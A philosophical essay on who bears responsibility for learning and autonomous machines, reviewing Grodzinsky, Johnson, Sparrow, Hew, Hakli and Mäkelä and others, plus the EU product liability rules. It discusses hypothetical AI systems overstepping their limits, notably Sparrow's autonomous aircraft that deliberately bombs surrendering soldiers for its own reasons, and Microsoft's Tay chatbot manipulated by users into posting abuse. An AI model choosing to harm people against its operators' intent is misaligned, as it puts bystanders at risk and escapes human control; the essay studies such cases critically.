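In 2008, Grodzinsky and colleagues asked whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. They concluded that the designer remains responsible, no matter how much of its program the agent can rewrite. They used Floridi and Sanders's idea of levels of abstraction but compared only two levels, the user's view of what the agent does and the designer's view of the table that controls it.

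A control table lists what a machine will do in each situation. A robot that brings patients their medicine might have one row for a patient who refuses a tablet (wait ten minutes and ask again) and another for a patient who wants a second tablet (withhold it). The table could be one of three kinds.

- An unmodifiable table stays as the designer wrote it. The robot may still seem to learn. If one row counts a patient's refusals and another moves her tablet to the afternoon after three of them, she may think the robot has got to know her, while the designer sees only two rows at work.
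- With a modifiable table, the robot can change some entries, such as the ten-minute wait, but perhaps not the rule against second tablets.
- With a fully modifiable table, the robot can change anything, including the rule against second tablets.

Grodzinsky and colleagues say that a machine with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Anyone who takes the designer's view can see how such a machine differs from a human being. They allow that a machine with a fully modifiable table might have a kind of learning and intentionality that meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, but they hold that its designer still has "strong moral responsibility".

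The claim that the designer of an unmodifiable table is fully responsible for what the robot does is fairly convincing, because everything it does comes from a row that the designer wrote. Full responsibility seems to mean that none of the responsibility passes to the machine. It can hardly mean full blame, since a designer can make an innocent mistake. The fully modifiable table needs a different argument, because after a year on the ward the robot may not be following any row that its designer wrote.

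Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued at the end of their 2008 paper that designers, buyers, the people who train neural networks and anyone who deploys an agent share the duty to avoid harm. In their view, none of these people can escape that duty by saying they didn't know what the agent would do, because their ignorance, deliberate or not, "is itself an ethical lapse". They quote this argument in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017).

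This list of people may also explain why the designer's responsibility is only "strong" in the last case. If a hospital lets the medicine robot learn on a ward where nurses routinely skip checks, the hospital has helped shape the robot's behavior and shares responsibility for it, so the designer's share can shrink without any of it passing to the robot.

But ignorance is not a lapse when nobody could have avoided it. John had an excuse for starting the treadmill if he could not have known what the button did. Miller and colleagues themselves say that developers understand learning software poorly because of the nature of the software, not because they are incompetent. The developers may still be at fault for releasing the software despite their ignorance, and that is a better basis for holding them responsible than the ignorance itself.

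### What could Tay's developers have known?

Miller and colleagues applied their argument to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to pick up human habits of speech from people on Twitter. Within 24 hours, it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The company said that some users had coordinated an attack on a weakness in the software. Microsoft had built in filters, run studies with varied groups of users and tested Tay under many conditions, but it had not prepared for this attack.

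Miller and colleagues don't accept this as a defence. They argue that learning software always has weaknesses of this sort, and that even if the developers couldn't anticipate the attack, they should have expected that Tay might do something unforeseen. They adapt a legal maxim to say that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse.

The comparison with the law is weak. We can expect people to know the law partly because they can look it up, but they have no way to look up what a chatbot will say after a day of talking with strangers. Knowing only that something unexpected might happen is not enough foresight to justify blame.

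But Microsoft had more specific knowledge than that. A program that copies the speech of strangers on a public website will probably copy some of their abuse, and the company evidently knew this, since it had prepared for many kinds of abuse. Its staff could also have limited the harm without predicting specific messages. Miller and colleagues say that people monitoring Tay closely on its first day could have kept the offensive messages from the public, and the attackers wouldn't have known whether they were succeeding.

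They contrast Tay with Candid, a social media platform whose learning software scored its users' posts and held back the worst ones. Candid's software also learned from conversation, but it published nothing of its own. Any mistake it made would mainly affect the person whose post it had blocked.

Miller and colleagues give a good reason for asking more of these developers than of others. Tay's software kept changing while the public used it, so its developers could not find and fix a fault as readily as they could in ordinary code. They therefore want developers to control the setting in which such software first learns, test it for longer, and be open about what they don't know. They also want better laws and something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They quote a 2011 passage in which they say they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

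Microsoft did not blame Tay for its messages but took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, welcomed the statement. She recommends that AI bots should never be responsible for anything, and thinks that keeping to this will take deliberate policy and leadership from powerful companies. But Microsoft took responsibility only for failing to foresee the messages, not for the messages themselves. Some of the responsibility for those surely belongs to the users who set out to produce them.

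### Designers and users as part of the action

Deborah Johnson's earlier paper *Computer systems* (2006) explains why people remain involved in what a machine does even when it runs by itself. She argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. On the traditional account of action she uses, an agent's mental states cause it to do something that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. She thinks computers can meet every part of this account except the mental states, which must include an "intending to act". Two people may have the same beliefs about a third, the same desire to stop her and a gun within reach, yet only one shoots. Johnson says the difference is the intending to act, which comes from the shooter's freedom.

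A computer has no such freedom, in her view, but unlike a stone, it isn't morally neutral. Its designers have built it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which she calls the computer's intentionality. Users then put it to work for their own purposes. She concludes that when a computer does something, the designer, the machine and the user are all involved, and that we can examine any of them morally.

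Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody is controlling the mine, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why it was in the field and why it exploded. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous, as if it were unconnected to what people did.

Johnson imagines a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them, and learns the most efficient way to do so. Over time, its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, the designer and user are just taking a risk with something they don't fully understand, and they ought to be careful.

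This fits poorly with her account of responsibility. Early in the paper, she says we don't hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee. Later, she says the learning program may have consequences its designer and user cannot foresee. It seems to follow that the designer and user are responsible for taking the risk but not for those consequences.

The difficulty is easy to miss because the author wants the program to do damage. Suppose instead that the program looked for vulnerable computers to repair them, and learned a method that crashed a hospital's network. Its author meant no harm and may have tested it carefully. Johnson's account shows whom we should question about the crash, but to decide whether they deserve blame, we would still need to know what kind of failure they could have foreseen and what they did to prevent it.

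Johnson also claims that computers can never be moral agents, although she says we have no way of knowing whether their freedom is or will be like ours. She doesn't need to rule out their moral agency to show that designers are responsible, since a designer could share responsibility with a machine that was also a moral agent.

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, made a similar argument against Floridi and Sanders. They argue that it can be dangerous to adopt a level of abstraction that hides the people who make and use a computer system, and that we should describe such systems in a way that keeps them connected to those people. For example, saying that a bank's software wrongly rejected a thousand loan applications may be accurate, but it leaves out the manager who bought the software and the executive who told the staff not to overrule it.

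Floridi could reply that he never meant to excuse the people who create artificial agents. But Johnson and Miller worry about what happens when other people adopt his way of describing machines. Their worry seems reasonable, because a bank facing a lawsuit has a strong motive to choose the description that leaves out its staff.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

Even if we consider the designers and users, perhaps none of them deserves blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that this will happen with sufficiently autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers, and it hasn't made a targeting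 error or misunderstood its orders. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge in this case.

Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers of an autonomous military aircraft only if they had been negligent. If they told the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

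Sparrow accepts that commanding officers are responsible for existing weapons, just as they are responsible for shells that land off target, because these weapons can find their own way to a target but do little more. He rejects the comparison for weapons that really choose their targets. If their autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would be less reliable, yet armies want them because they expect greater reliability. Sparrow's main point is that the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it, though he admits that the exact nature of this freedom remains mysterious.

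He argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must involve suffering. We could stop the machine's wages or destroy it, but a grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that it was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. If a machine could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does, it would be a person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking our soldiers' lives.

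Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Armies could avoid the problem by having a person approve every attack, but he expects them to stop doing so, because fighting is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can disrupt the communications link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on a computer to identify the target.

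His argument depends on his general claim that if an agent acts autonomously, we can't hold anyone else responsible for what it does. This claim is doubtful even for human beings. If a gang leader sends a man to kill a witness, the killer acts on his own decision, but we still hold the leader responsible for the murder.

Sparrow also defends the claim by describing agents who have in some sense chosen their own ends, which is close to moral autonomy. He then applies the claim to weapons that he expects to fall short of moral autonomy. Such a weapon may be autonomous enough to surprise the officer, but Sparrow hasn't shown that this surprise excuses the officer.

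He also supports his argument by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real decisions in battle that their commanders don't control, but they are too young to be held responsible for them. The problem would remain even if the children were reliable, and he suggests that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb. He thinks there is a range between simple tools and full moral agents where responsibility becomes very hard to assign, and that autonomous weapons are likely to enter it and stay there.

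However, when child soldiers massacre a village, most of us think the adults who armed them and sent them there are responsible. International law treats the recruitment of young children as a war crime. Sparrow could say that these adults are guilty of using child soldiers but not of each killing. This seems too generous to them, because a commander who sends armed ten-year-olds into a village knows what is likely to happen, and he doesn't have to control every shot to be responsible for the deaths.

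### Is it wrong to release an unpredictable machine?

If the adults are responsible because they sent the children, an officer might be responsible because he sent the weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) defend a similar view, which they call a "moral gambit". *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) describes it in a survey of replies to the responsibility gap. On this view, manufacturers or users who know that a machine might go wrong and use it anyway are responsible when it does.

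Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this would make people responsible for too much. A holidaymaker may know that he could be mugged, but if he takes sensible precautions and goes, he is not responsible for being mugged. They are right that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone responsible for the result. But their example differs from the weapon case because the holidaymaker risks only his own safety and there is a mugger to blame.

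Designers and users of a machine owe more care to people who never agreed to bear its risks. Miller and colleagues discuss a fatal crash in which Tesla's autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The autopilot was not learning software, but they regard its use on public roads as an experiment. The driver who died had chosen to take part, but the lorry driver had not.

The hardest case for the gambit is a machine that is safer than the alternative. Suppose an army has good evidence that its autonomous aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers once in 10,000 missions, while human pilots do so once in 1,000. An officer who sends the aircraft knowingly risks other people's lives, but sending pilots would be riskier. If the aircraft then attacks surrendering soldiers, we can hardly blame the officer for sending it.

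Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) would treat harm done by such a machine as an accident. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke explain that, on this view, some risk is always acceptable because nobody can reduce it to zero. If a machine stays below a tolerable level of risk, then on this view nobody is responsible for the harm that remains. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible when he does something wrong. But the employee is a moral agent, and they deny that machines are. A better comparison might be a vaccine that saves thousands of people and seriously harms one. We investigate what happened and compensate the patient, but we don't assume that somebody is guilty.

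Sparrow would probably reject the comparison with a vaccine, because his aircraft decided to kill those soldiers and had reasons for doing so. He accepts that accidents happen in a just war, so the disagreement is about whether a machine's choice can count as an accident. "Accident" seems the right word if a weapon fires because it has misclassified a white flag. It seems much less suitable for Sparrow's aircraft, especially if it bombed the column to avenge other robots, one of the motives he suggests.

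### Can people accept or share the responsibility?

Someone could also close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a high office could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The office-holder would make this commitment in exchange for the prestige of the office, and would not need any other causal connection with the harm.

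Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating. They add that it wouldn't work for self-driving cars, whose users hold no high office. The charge of scapegoating seems too harsh if the general volunteered, since scapegoats don't usually have a choice. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make anyone guilty. Sparrow says the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The general could give them a name but couldn't explain why the aircraft attacked.

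Other writers divide the responsibility among several people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by placing the weapon in the military chain of command. Armies already divide decisions this way. A minister may approve a weapon, a general may decide where to use it, and an officer may send it on a mission. Sparrow considers the programmer and the commanding officer separately and finds each too remote from the machine's decision, but perhaps several people each made a smaller mistake. The minister may have ignored a bad test result, and the officer may have sent the weapon to an area where soldiers were already surrendering.

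One objection is that if everyone is responsible, no one is. An AIhub article argues similarly that AI agents' actions result from training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs in ways that no individual fully controls, so a failure is "everyone's and no one's". But we don't normally require full control over an outcome to hold someone responsible. No individual fully controls a hospital, and we can still find out who failed to check the oxygen supply. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make the better objection that a member of a group may get a share of the blame without having been malicious, reckless or negligent. Blame can therefore be shared only among people who each did something wrong.

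Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose holding users responsible. They begin with a theory of punishment in which rights depend on duties. I have a right to act freely only if I respect the same right in others, and if I violate it, I forfeit some of my own freedom and the state may punish me. They infer that nothing should be free to act in society unless it can recognise this right and be blamed or punished for violating it. Machines can't do this, they argue, so they have no right to act freely. A user who sends out a machine lends it their own right to act but keeps the duties that come with that right, so the user is responsible before the machine has done anything.

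This explains why the owner of a self-driving car can't simply say the car did it. It is less convincing when the user knows much less than the manufacturer. If a company installs new software overnight and the car hits a cyclist in the morning, the owner may have had no reason to suspect a problem. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke say their approach would indirectly motivate companies to make safer machines. But blaming an innocent owner to influence a company looks rather like the scapegoating they criticise, and we could hold the company responsible directly.

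### Would a responsibility gap matter?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a problem to solve. Köhler (2020) compares responsibility for autonomous machines with responsibility for animals used as instruments, such as trained dogs, and treats the difficult cases as accidents. Königs (2022) challenges pessimists about the responsibility gap to show when, if ever, it occurs and why it would matter morally. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that writers like these underestimate the problem.

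Königs is right to ask why it would matter if nobody were responsible. If a company took every reasonable precaution and nobody did anything wrong, it isn't obvious that the victim loses anything by having nobody to blame. The victim may need money, an explanation and some assurance that the same thing won't happen again, but the company can provide all of these without being guilty. Sparrow thinks responsibility matters in war because respect for the enemy requires that somebody be responsible for each death, but that argument doesn't obviously extend to a faulty lift.

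Several writers have described situations in which people want to see someone punished but nobody deserves it. After a shocking accident, this desire could lead a court or an employer to punish the person closest to it, who may be a junior operator with very little control.

People disagree partly because they mean different things by responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Suppose a city has traffic lights that learn, and they delay an ambulance whose patient then dies. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the delay, a moral accountability gap if the engineers can't explain it to the family, and a public accountability gap if the city can't explain it to the public. Active responsibility concerns the future, and it is missing if nobody regards it as their job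 to keep ambulances moving.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that such distinctions make a solution harder to find, and would rather concentrate on who is blameworthy or punishable. But the distinctions are useful here, because the city could give someone the job of protecting ambulances from now on even if nobody deserves blame for what happened. The designers could also keep better records of why the lights change, which would help them answer questions like the family's next time.

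### Who pays when a product keeps learning?

As Marino and Tamburrini pointed out in reply to Matthias, the law can make a company pay for harm without a finding that anyone is to blame. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly applies this approach to products that learn. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court judging whether the product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

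For legal liability, this is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. In most cases, the manufacturer of his robot dog could still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. But that is much harder than proving that its own engineers didn't foresee the gallop.

Manufacturers can also normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, which might have suited makers of learning machines. But this defence doesn't apply if the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still under the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps updating its robot dogs will therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that their dangerous behaviour developed after the sale.

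The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss, so the executive left on the 34th floor by the lift would get nothing under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises the question of how long developers should remain accountable for what they make. The directive usually sets a limit of ten years from the date the product went on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. If a household robot injured someone in its eleventh year, a claim would normally be too late, even if the robot had learned the dangerous behaviour only a week earlier, unless somebody had substantially modified it since it went on the market.

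## Can a machine be autonomous if people made its program and chose its goals?

A machine could in principle share responsibility with its designers, but several writers have argued that no machine can be a moral agent in its own right, because people made its program and chose its goals. If they are correct, no amount of learning or working alone could make a machine a moral agent in its own right.

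### What did Samuel put into his checkers program?

The dispute was under way by 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people used this belief to dismiss the dangers of automation, because they assumed that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing.

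His main counterexample was a program that learns to play checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops sometimes to review past games and look for the weights that best fit the games that ended in a win.

Suppose a program starts by giving one point for each extra piece and 0.1 for each extra move available. One option wins a piece but loses three available moves, so it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Another wins no pieces but adds two available moves, so it scores 0.2. The program takes the piece. If its past games then lead it to raise the weight for available moves to 0.5, taking the piece scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the other option scores 1. The program now chooses the other option, although nobody told it to.

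Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these machines could beat the people who had programmed them. People who played against them said the machines showed originality in both their tactics and their weights. Wiener accepted that people had fixed the list of features, but concluded that the machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.

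The two men agreed about what the program could do. Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its author. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He didn't tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether the feature was good or bad.

They disagreed about what counts as putting something into a program. In a broad sense, Samuel put in everything, because the program's play followed from its code and the games it had played. In the same sense, Euclid put into his geometry every theorem that follows from his axioms, but we don't credit him with proofs that others found centuries later. In a narrower sense, a programmer puts in only what he chooses or at least knows about, so Samuel put in the features and the aim of winning, but not the weights.

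Samuel's argument about intentions was stronger. He decided that the program should try to win, and like Menace, it could never learn to question that goal. Wiener's own warnings support Samuel. In one, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory is dangerous because it keeps pursuing the goal he gave it, so Wiener showed that a machine can act in ways its makers didn't predict, and in practice can't control, without choosing a goal.

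Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently thought nobody would want the second option, but some later defenders of robots accepted something close to it.

### Does PERI choose to drop the globe?

Selmer Bringsjord argues that robots will never have an autonomous will because they can't do anything that people haven't programmed them to do. Sullins describes an experiment Bringsjord did with PERI, a robot in his laboratory. PERI can hold on to a globe, which represents a good act, or drop it, which represents a bad one. A program written by people determines which it does. PERI could surprise them only if they added a random factor, but then that factor would determine what happened. Bringsjord concludes that in either case PERI hasn't made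 a free choice and is not a moral agent.

A checkers program can surprise its author because the author doesn't know which weights it will learn. So Bringsjord is wrong that only a random factor could produce a surprise, but he could drop this claim and keep the rest of his argument. Whatever a robot does either follows from its program and experience or is partly random, and neither seems to make the choice the robot's own.

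But as Sullins replies, culture and upbringing program people too. He says people fail Bringsjord's standard just as PERI does, so moral agency can't require the robust free will that Bringsjord demands.

Bringsjord could insist that a human choice is neither determined nor random, because the person is its ultimate source. He would then need to explain what this third kind of choice is and why no machine could make one. Unless he does, the reply succeeds against his general argument, and a robot doesn't lack autonomy just because its actions have causes.

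However, it doesn't follow that PERI is as autonomous as a person. Sullins requires the agents in an interaction to have a comparable degree of intentionality and free will, at least as they appear at that level, and PERI doesn't meet this requirement. If someone told you to drop a globe, you might ask whose it was, or refuse because a child was standing underneath. PERI has two options and no reason to prefer either, and only the experimenters think of dropping the globe as bad. The best reasons for denying that PERI is a moral agent don't depend on who wrote its program.

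Joseph Emile Nadeau drew the opposite conclusion from how robots work. In a paper that Sullins discusses, he argued that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, which only a strictly logical theorem prover could do. He concluded that because human brains don't work this way, the first free agents on Earth would be robots. Nadeau's standard is far too strict, but he was right that a program could give a robot reasons as well as instructions. If PERI held on to the globe because dropping it would hurt somebody, and let go once that person had moved away, its program would seem more like its character than an outside force.

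### Following the rules back to people

In 2014, Patrick Hew made the argument from origin more precise. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, he proposed that an agent can deserve praise or blame only if its rules and the means of supplying them do not come entirely from outside humans.

To apply this test, we ask what supplied a system's rules, then what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every chain of suppliers reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for it. A mousetrap fails the test at the first step because people decided that pressure on the trigger should release the trap.

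More sophisticated machines fail a few steps later. In each of these cases, Hew finds something fixed that a human programmer supplied.

| Technology | What the machine can change | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying code | Its own instructions | The section of code that makes the changes |
| Machine learning | How it turns inputs into outputs | The learning program |
| Meta-adaptive system | How it adapts | The logic for changing how it adapts |
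| Evolutionary computing | A population of possible solutions | The methods of growth and selection |

Hew argues that people do not become less responsible when they build a machine that builds another machine, and so on for a thousand generations. If the last machine is a mousetrap, it is no more praiseworthy than any other mousetrap. He also imagines that we switch on a single machine without knowing what it will build. It seems reasonable to hold us responsible for the result, and it would be odd if we were excused because we later learned that the machine had worked through a thousand generations inside its casing.

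A machine could escape the test if the parts that supply its rules formed a loop, with one part supplying the rules of a second, which in turn rewrote the rules of the first. Hew thinks this is beyond foreseeable technology, though he doesn't say it is impossible. He suggests that networks of connected units, such as neural networks, might achieve it, but not if people set the strengths of the connections by training them.

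But a simple loop seems easy to build. A student could write two short programs, each storing the rule by which the other changes, and let them edit each other. Nobody would think this brought either program closer to deserving praise. Hew could require the changes to make the original rules unrecognisable, but he doesn't specify how large they must be. He also offers only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not make anything a moral agent. But if the loop is this easy to build, his condition can't be used to show that artificial moral agents are infeasible.

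The test is also generous to people. Hew says that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules, so the line of suppliers never has to end with somebody else. This seems true, but we want to know why it is true of her and not of a machine that revises its own rules. One reason might be that people supplied the machine's method of revision, but she didn't supply hers either, since it came from her genes and upbringing. Her line doesn't end entirely with other people partly because some of it ends in natural selection, which is hard to see as her achievement.

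It is also unclear what counts as a supplier of rules. Matthias's rover learned which slopes to avoid from images it collected on Mars. If the Martian ground supplied some of the rover's rules, then not all of those rules trace back to humans, and the rover passes the test. If only the learning program counts as a supplier, the rover fails, but then a child's experience shouldn't count as a supplier of her rules either.

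### Groups, robots and their makers

Hakli and Mäkelä develop the argument from origin differently, by asking whether an agent's values are its own. They first compare robots with human groups, which people also create for a purpose and which can also seem to have minds of their own.

A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three people will buy a house for their club if it is both sound and affordable. Ann thinks it is both, Bob thinks it is sound but too expensive, and Carol thinks it is affordable but not sound. If they vote on each question separately, they will decide by two votes to one that the house is sound, and by two votes to one that it is affordable. The club therefore buys it, even though two of its three members think it shouldn't.

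Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the members remain in control even in cases like this, where the group's view seems independent of theirs, because they wanted the group to work this way. The members' reason for creating the group becomes the core of its values, and the decision procedure they chose is its capacity for critical reflection. The group can also act only through members who control their own parts in its actions. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that holding the group itself responsible would be unfair.

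The comparison with a club only partly applies to robots, because a club can never act without its members, while a robot can eventually operate without continuous human control. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need another reason to think that a robot's dependence on its makers undermines its responsibility, and they point to the robot's history.

### Ann, Beth and the reward function

Many arguments against robot responsibility rest on a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Roboticists can always reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting that engineers will succeed in building all such capacities. They imagine robots that are conscious, have emotions, understand the consequences of their actions, reflect critically on their values and adopt those that seem best supported by reasons. They still doubt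 that these robots would be morally responsible, because they think responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired its capacities and values.

This idea comes from Alfred Mele's historical account of autonomy. In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has considered carefully over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working all day and, when she reflects on her new life, fully approves of it.

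Ann and Beth now have the same relevant psychology, yet Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, the difference must lie in their histories. Hakli and Mäkelä think that building and programming a robot is more like what the dean did to Beth than like the way Ann came by her values. Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. A robot needs some built-in objective, such as a reward function to maximise. Otherwise, it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn.
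2. This objective is one of the robot's "pro-attitudes", Mele's term for attitudes such as values and preferences.
3. The robot did not arrange to have this pro-attitude, and it can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it.
4. A pro-attitude of this kind is compelled, so it isn't authentically the robot's own.
5. The robot's responsibility for actions rooted in compelled pro-attitudes is therefore undermined.

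The brainwashers removed Beth's own values, but a new robot has none to remove. Mele also considers a devil who creates an agent with values that it endorses from its first moment and can't shed. He still regards those values as compelled, even though the devil didn't override any earlier ones.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that robots can learn and surprise their designers, but they argue that the built-in objective still guides the learning. They also deny that they are simply repeating Bringsjord's argument, since they think only some kinds of outside cause destroy autonomy.

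Step 3 seems to contradict the initial assumption that a robot can reflect on its values and adopt better ones. If it can, it is hard to see why it couldn't also decide that its original objective was bad and give it up, just as the mercenary in the story gave up his father's values. If it can't reflect in this way, it lacks a capacity that people have, and we can see that without knowing its history.

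Their remarks about groups suggest a reply, since the members' purpose gives a group the point of view from which it reflects, and a designer's objective might do the same for a robot. Whenever the robot examined that objective, it would then approve of it, as Beth approves of her new life. But the mercenary also began with his father's point of view, and he presumably escaped it because he had other feelings and attachments that conflicted with it. A robot with several built-in objectives that could conflict might be able to do the same.

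Step 2 is also doubtful. Engineers use a reward function to adjust a robot during training, and they can often remove it afterward without changing how the robot behaves. The function is then more like a teacher's marking scheme than something the robot wants. A pupil may learn to write clearly to get good marks, and years later do it because she cares about her readers.

Suppose engineers train a care robot with a score that rewards it for keeping patients calm, and it somehow develops a habit of telling them the truth even when this upsets them. If the training continues, the habit will lower the robot's score and probably disappear. If the training has stopped, it can't remove the habit, but the robot can't learn anything new from the score either. So the robot could replace its designers' values with ones acquired after manufacture only if it had some way of changing its values besides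 learning from experience, such as reflection.

Some philosophers suggest that a robot could still be partly responsible as a member of a team with humans. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. This seems right, at least about blame. If an orchestra gives a bad concert, the players may share the blame, but the violins can't. The reply is conditional, though, so it gives no further reason to deny that robots are moral agents.

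### Agents designed from the beginning

Someone could reject Mele's verdict on Beth. Harry Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for an action if they identify with what moves them to do it, whatever caused them to identify with it. On a view like his, responsibility depends only on an agent's present capacities, so Beth is as responsible as Ann, and a robot with all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant would be responsible too.

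Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, rejects this view because he thinks Beth plainly isn't autonomous. Many people will agree, but our reaction to Beth may depend on what she lost. The brainwashers destroyed values she had spent years developing, whereas building a robot destroys no such values. A closer comparison would be a person whom someone designed from the beginning.

Mele later invented such a person. Diana, who knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will cause the event. Ernie has ideal self-control and acts on his own careful judgement. In a modified version, Diana plans everything he will ever do.

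Derk Pereboom describes less powerful designers, neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. Plum can generally take moral reasons into account, but in the circumstances he eventually faces, his selfish reasoning leads him to murder a man called White. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible for the murder, whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before it.

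John Martin Fischer thinks a person's history matters to responsibility, but he disagrees about both Ernie and Plum. Gudmunsen explains that Fischer excuses adults like Beth, whose way of reasoning somebody has replaced, because the new one isn't their own. Ernie has only ever had one way of reasoning, so it is his. Even Mele thinks that anyone who believes freedom is compatible with determinism should see Ernie as free and responsible, because his egg doesn't differ significantly from any other egg in a deterministic universe.

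This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä because they take their account of autonomy from Mele and also think autonomy is compatible with determinism. The best way to reconcile Mele's remarks about Ernie and the devil is probably to say that the devil's creature can't shed its values, while Ernie, with his ideal self-control, perhaps can. On this reading, the problem with the creature is that its designer left it unable to change, not that somebody designed it.

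If Fischer is right, engineers could build a responsible robot from scratch, but they might have to be careful about updating it. Suppose a company sells a care robot that has developed its own values, then replaces those values overnight with a desire to sell insurance. This would be roughly what the dean did to Beth.

Someone can act wrongly in making an agent that is nevertheless responsible for what it does, as when parents have a child only to provide an heir to the family business. Bartłomiej Chomanski argues that it is manipulative to program an artificial person to find its deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because the designer leaves it practically no choice about how to live. This may be a good reason not to build such a servant, but it doesn't show that the servant wouldn't be responsible for its actions.

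### Could evolution remove the designer?

Gudmunsen defends a narrower version of the argument from origin. He holds that an agent doesn't act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. He takes the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. An action's causal source is whichever of its causes is most reliably connected with it across different circumstances.

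Suppose a friend rings you and you decide to go home. If your car had broken down, you would have taken the train, but you wouldn't have gone if you had decided to stay. The friend's call helped cause your journey, but you might easily have ignored it, so your decision is the causal source. In the modified story about Ernie, by contrast, Diana's choice is the causal source of everything he does, because she would have built him differently if the circumstances had called for it. Gudmunsen thinks the same is true of most designers and their machines.

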